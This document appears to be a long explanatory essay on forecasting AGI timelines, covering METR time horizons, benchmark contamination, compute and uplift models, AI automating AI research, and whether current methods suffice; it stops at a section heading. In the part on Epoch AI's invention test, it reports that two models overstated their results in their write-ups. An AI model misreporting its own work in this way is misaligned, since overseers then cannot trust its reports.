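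The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argues that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 is temporary. Developers were then expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing budgets, which they could multiply many times very cheaply. Once it took up a large share, further increases would cost as much as any other scaling, and in 2026 or 2027 the horizon would go back to doubling every seven months. The earlier gains would remain, since two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven leaves the horizon about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been.

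Some readers of the post thought the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% horizon seemed to be back on its older, slower trend. A few months later, Mythos Preview doubled the record 80% horizon, from 1.5 hours to 3.1. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) went further in February, arguing that METR's data fitted an S-shaped curve whose fastest growth had already passed. METR objects that when only the left side of such a curve is visible, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. Later results also count against the claim. Past the midpoint of an S-curve, the horizon should gain fewer hours each month, but it gained more than ten hours between November 2025 and April 2026, twice as much as in all the years before.

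Extrapolating from long-run trends has produced errors too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, which looked too low within weeks. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added only a little in case the recent pace was faster. Yet estimates from short periods are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, using different tasks and a few more models, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

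Forecasters do better to choose the window of data by what caused the trend than by how well a line fits. If reasoning models and reinforcement learning produced the faster pace, the window should start in 2024, and the forecaster should say what would end that pace, such as reinforcement learning using up the available computing power. Testing the choice on held-out data, as Epoch AI did, guards against picking the window that gives the preferred answer. The recent pace deserves the most weight for the next year or two. Further ahead, the long-run pace deserves more, because the causes of the recent pace may not last. The forecast should show the dates that each pace gives.

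### Saturation, contamination and training to the test

When a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models can do nearly everything in it, scores level off even though the models may still be improving. METR's time horizons are limited instead by the length of its tasks. None of the 228 tasks is longer than about 30 hours, so estimates for the strongest models depend on how METR draws the curve past the data. Other reasonable curves reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, and the newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's own staff urged caution about it. METR also found a mistake in its calculation in early 2026. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models.

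Recording every model since Mythos Preview as "16 hours" would make progress appear to have stopped in April 2026. Those models should go into the fit as "at least 16 hours" or not at all, until someone has measured them and their predecessors on longer tasks.

Contamination, in which test questions or answers get into the training data, tends instead to make progress look faster than it is. It usually raises the newest models' scores most, because published tasks have had longer to spread. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning problems that suited the model.

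An inflated final score, whatever its cause, distorts the estimated doubling time more when the window is short. Suppose the true doubling time is 131 days and the last model's horizon is too long by the same ratio, 12 to 7. A line from the first model to the last gives a doubling time of about 103 days if they are one year apart, and 120 days if they are three years apart.

Developers can also train a model for a test without seeing its questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when leading models had horizons between one and four hours, only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range, and their topics were public. Mastering one more of those tasks raises the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. A company could do this by accident, by training its models on popular kinds of programming problems.

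A higher benchmark score may bring little extra usefulness. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-Bench Verified. If that share stays the same as scores rise, the benchmark overstates AI's ability but still gives a fair idea of how fast it is improving. If the share grows because developers are training models for the tests, the benchmark also overstates the rate of improvement. Repeating the maintainers' review on each new generation of models would show whether the share is growing.

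## Modelling computing power and the automation of AI research

Extending a trend line works only while the causes of the trend stay equally strong, and two of them may change. Developers could run short of chips, electricity or money, which would slow AI progress. AI could also take over more of AI research, which would speed up progress. Some forecasters therefore model these causes to estimate when AGI could arrive.

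### Biological Anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

Most of these models measure progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If *C* is the computation that goes into training a model and *S* is the efficiency of the software compared with some base year, effective compute is

*E* = *C* × *S*.

A developer who uses four times as much computation as last year, with algorithms that are three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute.

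Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) estimated how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. No AI of the time came close, so Cotra used biology as a guide. The lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over all of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford each amount. The combined forecast had a median of 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate research seemed enough to start the transformation.

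Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) kept the comparison with the brain but added a feedback loop. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, it adds to the research effort, which improves the software and raises effective compute, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Davidson's own settings gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

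### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has built a model that relies on measurements of current AI instead of the brain. It works in five steps:

1. Human researchers, AI assistance and experiments together produce better software.
2. Software efficiency multiplied by training computation gives effective compute, which the model converts into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The August 2026 version starts from a score of 161, rising by 15 points a year.
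3. At some level of effective compute, AI becomes an Automated Coder. AI speeds up coding well before that, but experiments still need chips, and somebody still has to choose which ones to run.
4. AI also gains research taste, the ability to choose a promising direction, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. An AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do AI research without people.
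5. The model estimates how fast such an AI would improve itself, and converts research ability into general ability to get a date for TED-AI.

The AI Futures Project calls the conversion in step 5 very rough, so its dates for TED-AI have a weaker basis than its dates for Automated Coder. Only some of the other settings are based on measurements, and the rest are guesses. The project runs the model many times with different values to produce a probability distribution.

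Research taste has the largest effect on what happens after Automated Coder. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the authors, disagreed about how quickly AI acquires it. Lifland's central value for the relevant setting was 2.1, and Kokotajlo's was 3.0. When Lifland put his own value into Kokotajlo's version, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years, according to a comment by the AI Futures Project. Lifland has since raised his value to 2.3.

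The August version also includes a delay for retraining, which earlier versions left out. A better algorithm does not produce a better model until the developer has trained one with it, so even very fast research takes time to have an effect. Adding the delay made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

Choices like these can matter more than new data. The group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one did, mainly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. New evidence since the earlier model moved the date by less.

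### Three ways to locate Automated Coder

The model depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which nobody has measured. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate this amount in three ways in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The oldest way to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive uses METR's time horizon. The forecaster guesses how long a task such a coder could complete, then extends the trend to that length. In April, AI Futures reported that Kokotajlo had lowered this requirement from three years of work to one, at 80% reliability, and put the doubling time at four months. A working year is 9.3 doublings longer than the 3.1 hours Claude Mythos Preview reached in April 2026, so the trend would get there around May 2029 if each doubling took four months. The date would be earlier only if later doublings took less time, and forecasters disagree strongly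 about whether they will. It is also possible that no finite time horizon is enough.

Another method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company devotes to serving customers.

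The authors give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help, so they track uplift minus 1, which they expect to grow roughly exponentially. The current uplift and its growth rate are enough to set the level for Automated Coder in the full model.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. But the same people chose the settings for each method, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift method before choosing settings for the full one. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had arrived at similar dates.

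### A simple uplift model

A reader can do the simple version by hand. If uplift is now *u* and uplift minus 1 doubles every *D* months, it will reach the level *U* of an Automated Coder after

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

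| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Automated Coder requires 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |

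The requirement affects the forecast least, although it is the input that relies most on guesswork. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, because uplift is growing fast by then. The doubling time has the largest effect, because the whole wait is proportional to it.

The model leaves out chips, researchers and research taste, and its constant doubling time may be too long or too short. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as Automated Coder approaches. A shortage of chips could lengthen it.

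### The authors' dates

The dates for Automated Coder below come from all the evidence each author considered, including the model. Halstead joined the forecasts in August.

| Author | Median in December 2025 | Median in April 2026 | August 2026: 10th percentile | August 2026: median | August 2026: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
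| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors nearly agree about the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years about the latest. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in it and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output, and in August his median date for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away.

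All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project adopted this condition in August, after finding that some of its authors had been assuming it and others had not thought much about it. The forecasts leave out regulation, a voluntary pause and any other deliberate slowdown, although the authors are campaigning for one. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would expect later dates.

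### How much AI speeds up researchers

The uplift method depends on knowing how much AI speeds up people's work, which they are bad at estimating. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

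METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part in a study where they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as close to a lower bound. Both studies also predate the models that researchers at AI companies now use.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In September 2025, the median reported uplift was 1.25x among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By the following spring, staff using Mythos Preview reported an average of 4x. If both figures are right, uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo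 used 5 months to give weight to researchers who thought growth was slower.

A constant exaggeration would have little effect on the estimated doubling time. If staff always claimed twice the true gain, the true figures would be 1.125x and 2.5x, and uplift minus 1 would still have grown twelvefold. But the two surveys covered different groups, and one result is a median while the other is a geometric mean, so part of the growth may come from the change in method. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

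In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji to indicate how much the newest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported uplift had risen to 12x. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) tests such claims by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The 98% figure assumes that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so a sevenfold speedup for each person is worth as much as having 49 times as many people.

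OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The same calculation gives an uplift of only about 1.3x, but this is relative to GPT-5.2, which was already a capable programmer, so the uplift over having no AI must be larger. The true figure is probably well above 1.3x and well below 12x. This range is too wide for a useful forecast, because starting from October 2026 with Kokotajlo's other estimates, 12x would bring an Automated Coder in about four months and 1.3x in about two and a half years.

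### Tests of AI doing research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude had led. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of these figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation holds only if the last tasks are about as easy to automate as the first. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so its date for full automation is more likely to be too early than too late.

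*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research taste directly. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill could not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence that models' research taste is not far behind their coding ability, at least when someone else has chosen the problem and progress is measurable.

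AI did much worse when it had to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. The experiments cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

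In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished human work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and the models in both studies are no longer the newest. Even so, the results together indicate that AI can already write the code for a study and choose good experiments within a well-defined problem, but is less reliable at finding new ideas and judging whether its results are sound. An Automated Coder needs only the ability to write code, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher needs all four abilities.

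### METR's assessment and the November forecasts

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast and also looked for the cause. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. The main published evidence for the faster pace was Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

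METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

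From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8. Using the 1.4 for all developers, with the same 80% share, would give only about 1.3. The difference matters because 1.7 was far above what most forecasters expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and even Kokotajlo's version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November.

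Five days after METR's report, the group published new forecasts based on several methods. The forecast dates are for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than Automated Coder.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
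| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's median forecast for Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

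The February date is the least reliable in the table. It comes from keeping only the small set of unusual runs that matched one new measurement. The model had given that measurement less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong. The authors also consider this possibility and had not found a firm explanation. When they also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations avoid this problem but depend on less than two years of data, much of it from Anthropic's own staff or models.

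### The feedback argument

The case for very early dates is that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research effort as the one before, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If each doubling also triples the research effort AI can supply, the next one takes two-thirds as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8 and 5.3 months, and in theory infinitely many would fit into 36 months. Physical limits would stop the process, but only after enormous gains. If each doubling multiplies research effort by only 1.5, progress slows, with the second and third doublings taking 16 and 21 months.

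These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. Some feedback is certain once AI does useful research, but it will keep accelerating progress only if AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

Cotra argues that the feedback at Anthropic must already be large. Effective compute grows through both training computation and software. If software normally accounts for between half and two-thirds of the growth, and training computation stays on trend, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each:

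output = √(labour × experiments).

If experiments stay on trend, labour must be multiplied by the square of the desired speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra uses a software speedup of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that today's uplift is about 10x, close to the 12x from Anthropic's Slack polls. But the polls are weak evidence, and the rest of the calculation depends on experiments having stayed on trend.

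### Chips, ideas and other bottlenecks

Tadepalli doubts that they did. METR ruled out training computation as the main cause of the acceleration, but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its usual trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. AI would then account for less of the acceleration, and Anthropic could not repeat the gain indefinitely without buying many more chips.

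A fixed number of chips can also break the feedback loop. In the invented example, each doubling of capability tripled AI's research labour. Under Cotra's square-root formula, tripling labour without adding chips multiplies research output by only 1.73. Output would have to double to keep the next wait at 12 months, so the wait grows to nearly 14. The waits would shrink only if each doubling of capability more than quadrupled AI's labour.

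The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by an estimated 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, but Epoch AI expects that growth to slow. A company can move chips from serving customers to running experiments, but it then loses revenue that would pay for more chips.

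Better research taste is the main way around a shortage of chips. If AI gets 2.3 times as much from each experiment, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, the effect is the same as having 2.3 times as many chips. The fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model usually come from improvements in taste alone. If the three-month doubling in TasteVal extended to real research, taste would improve several times faster than the chip supply grows. The poor results in Epoch AI's test of invention are a reason to doubt that the doubling extends that far.

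Work other than coding sets another limit. Suppose that a researcher spends half of the week on coding and half on tasks that AI does not speed up. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of research finished. In general, if coding takes up a share *f* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *f* at 0.5 and *s* at 10, this is about 1.8. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to use Anthropic's rising output of code to estimate how much faster its researchers work. One objection in the discussion of this estimate is that when code is easier to produce, people can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often, so the amount of code can grow much faster than the value of the research. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October report in Ars Technica of a study with a similar result. Programmers with AI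 agents produced more code but did not finish more software, because the time people needed to review the code offset the gain.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is the strongest outside evidence for the feedback argument, but other researchers cannot check METR's analysis of the bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's latest models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic on public benchmarks. If better internal AI were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that a gap in unreleased models may remain.

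Even if AI research were completely automated, there would still be a further step to AGI. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often expect this step to be slow, because AI developers would need data from fields outside AI research, where collecting it takes time. METR's report has little bearing on how long this step would take, because it concerns research inside an AI company, on tasks that are mostly well specified. A forecaster can therefore accept that a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 and still expect AGI to come years later.

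The evidence supports an earlier date for Automated Coder than most of the August medians. It gives less support to the November forecast of TED-AI, which depends on METR's estimate being right for reasons outsiders cannot see, feedback overcoming every bottleneck, and research skill transferring quickly to other work.

### Evidence that would separate the two arguments

Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing how much computing power its researchers used for experiments before and after October 2025. If computing power stayed on trend while progress doubled, AI labour is the most likely cause of the doubling. If it grew much faster than usual, the labour uplift could be far below 10x.

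A company could also measure uplift by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for two months, then having reviewers judge the results without knowing which teams had the model. The reviewers would need to judge improvements to AI, since lines of code and completed tasks are poor measures of research. The company would lose some progress during the trial, which may be why no company has published such a trial.

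The pace of progress over the next year will also help show whether the feedback from automating AI research outweighs the bottlenecks. If it does, Anthropic's models should soon improve at well over twice the old rate, without a matching rise in computing power. If a shortage of chips or ideas is holding research back, the pace should level off even as staff report ever larger speedups.

Epoch AI's test would be worth repeating with a training method invented after the newest models finished training. A model that matched that method would be supplying new ideas of the kind that, according to the bottleneck argument, still have to come from people.

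## Judging whether current methods can reach AGI

The bottleneck argument assumes that people will still have to supply the new ideas. That assumption is part of a wider dispute about whether current methods can reach AGI. These methods are pretraining on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning, long chains of thought, and the software that turns a model into an agent. If they are enough, the date of AGI depends mainly on money, chips and time. If they lack something essential, the date also depends on when somebody finds it, which nobody can predict from a trend line. Sarma and colleagues call this dispute arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

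### The argument that current methods are enough

The argument has four premises:

1. Models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data.
2. The improvement is general, so it extends to tasks unlike those in the training data.
3. Reinforcement learning, tools and better scaffolding can make up for the remaining weaknesses.
4. Developers will reach AGI before they run out of chips, money or data.

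Predictable improvement has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have found that a model's loss falls as a power of the computation *C* that goes into training it:

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*).

Doubling *C* multiplies the loss by 2^(−*b*), however large *C* already is. If *b* is 0.05, each doubling lowers the loss by about 3.4%. This pattern, called a scaling law, has held over several orders of magnitude.

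It is harder to establish that the improvement is general. A single model can do competent work in fields as different as programming, mathematics and medicine. Critics reply that a model can produce fluent answers by matching patterns in its training data, and in 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrots" for such systems. Models fail on some problems that differ from their training data, although the study Sarma and colleagues cite for this dates from 2024.

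A 2023 analysis argued that scoring methods account for many of the sudden jumps in ability that some researchers believed occur once models are large enough. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 80% to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 60%, so a pass-or-fail test shows a leap. Steady improvement is easier to forecast, but it weakens the hope that an ability with no trace in today's models will appear in larger ones.

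Language models may run out of high-quality public text, by one estimate between 2026 and 2032. Developers can generate synthetic data, but nobody knows whether it can fully replace human writing. Wiblin adds that by 2030 the AI industry will be taking a huge share of all the chips and memory produced, so it will no longer be able to grow by diverting supply from phones and games consoles.

In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed AI researchers, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That result is now dated, because they answered before coding agents worked well and about 18 months before AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which some respondents may not have counted as scaling.

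### The argument that something is missing

Critics of current methods argue that AGI needs some particular ability, that more of the same training will not produce it, and that nothing else can substitute for it. They have proposed several candidates:

- Learning on the job. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it keeps a lesson only if its software saves a note and shows it the note later. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.
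- World models. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that systems trained to predict the next token have no internal model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by observation and predicts abstract representations instead of tokens.
- Sample efficiency. People can learn a new skill from a few examples. Wiblin lists this, together with coping in situations far from the training data, among the areas where models are still much weaker than people.
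- Reliability. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems had trouble recovering from basic errors in long workflows.

These arguments were influential in autumn 2025, when several guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast said that AI could not do significant jobs without a major change in design or a hundredfold gain in reliability. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said agents would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that they were transforming the profession. As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had made no progress in between on learning on the job or on world models. He attributes the agents' improvement to models becoming less likely to fail at each step.

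If an agent has probability *ε* of making a fatal mistake at each step, it finishes *n* steps with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which is 50% when *n* is about 0.69/*ε*. An error rate of 0.7% allows tasks of about 100 steps, and 0.35% allows about 200. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish, so gradual improvement can make a useless agent useful within months.

The critics were wrong about coding because they assumed that nothing could substitute for the missing abilities. An agent that can run tests, read its own notes and try again does not need to learn as a person does. Success in coding does not show whether such substitutes will work in jobs that have no tests.

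Someone can think that current methods are missing something and still expect AGI soon. In 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. A stronger version of the argument is that current systems also cannot make the creative leap needed to invent the missing architecture, so automating AI research would not help and AGI would take longer. This version would be wrong if models can produce original ideas, and the best evidence on that question came from mathematics in 2026.

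### Whether models can produce new ideas

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was an ordinary language model and used no mathematical software. Wiblin says it listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until only one was left. The successful method came from a distant branch of mathematics, and everything it required was already in the published literature. Mathematicians had missed it partly because most of them believed the conjecture and partly because the work was so tedious, though one had started on the same approach before giving up.

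Wiblin was not very impressed. In July he wrote that he was a little surprised AI had not achieved more in mathematics, and that he would change his mind if models began to produce sudden insights that reframed a whole problem. He also noted that people rarely solve problems that way. Mathematicians, too, mostly apply familiar tools to new problems.

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved about 234 of the 372 (63%) and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems it attempted. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

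The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) identifies a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, as the result that stunned leading mathematicians. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes Roman Sauer, whose own research relies on a trick borrowed from ergodic theory. Sauer called two of the model's solutions "deeply creative". Both used the same trick, which was already in the published literature, in new places, on two almost unrelated problems.

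The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is the strongest evidence of originality but also the hardest to interpret, because a person and a model worked on it together. In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of which was itself new, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The argument needs a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed making the chain as long as the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected that step alone to astonish other mathematicians.

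According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March, months before the proof, that he was fairly sure a solution would require either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between two separate areas. If Tao was right, the proof contains something new, and Alpöge says Claude supplied a good part of it. Williams cautions that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

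Gary Marcus disagrees about how much credit the model deserves. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He also wrote, two days after the announcement, that the proof had not yet produced any new techniques, but Alpöge's account counts against this. Marcus's point about human guidance is a good objection for the Riemann hypothesis but a much weaker one for the October results. OpenAI says most of those came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

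These results show that models can do more than repeat what is in their training data. They may still mostly combine existing techniques, but most human researchers do too, and this would not keep AI from doing their work. It is still unclear whether a model can choose a worthwhile question and reframe a field without a person to direct it, because people selected all 4,000 of the October problems and Alpöge set the direction for the Riemann proof.

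### What mathematics implies for other fields

Proofs are far easier to check than to find. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified Alpöge's enormous proof in about a day. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and two of the proof-checkers each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result.

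A good checker makes an unreliable problem-solver valuable. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect checker, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of finding at least one correct answer. Now suppose the model writes plans, 10% of which are good, and the only check is a manager who approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The manager approves 9% of all plans correctly and 18% mistakenly, so two-thirds of the approved plans are bad. More attempts produce more approved plans, but the share of bad ones stays the same.

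Marcus therefore expects little of this ability to carry over to biology, business or robotics. He compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little outside chess. He also stresses that the proof relied heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a general model produced the unit distance result without Lean, though its developers might still have used automatic checking to train it. In October, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure for outsiders to tell a step towards AGI from clever use of Lean and synthetic data.

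The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky sees almost the same limits to current methods as Marcus does, but draws a much more alarming conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. If AI research is testable enough, the limits of current methods might matter less, because AI could help to find better ones. The proofs provide little evidence about AI's ability to do work that nobody can definitely test, and most jobs include a lot of such work.

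### Why training favours clean tasks

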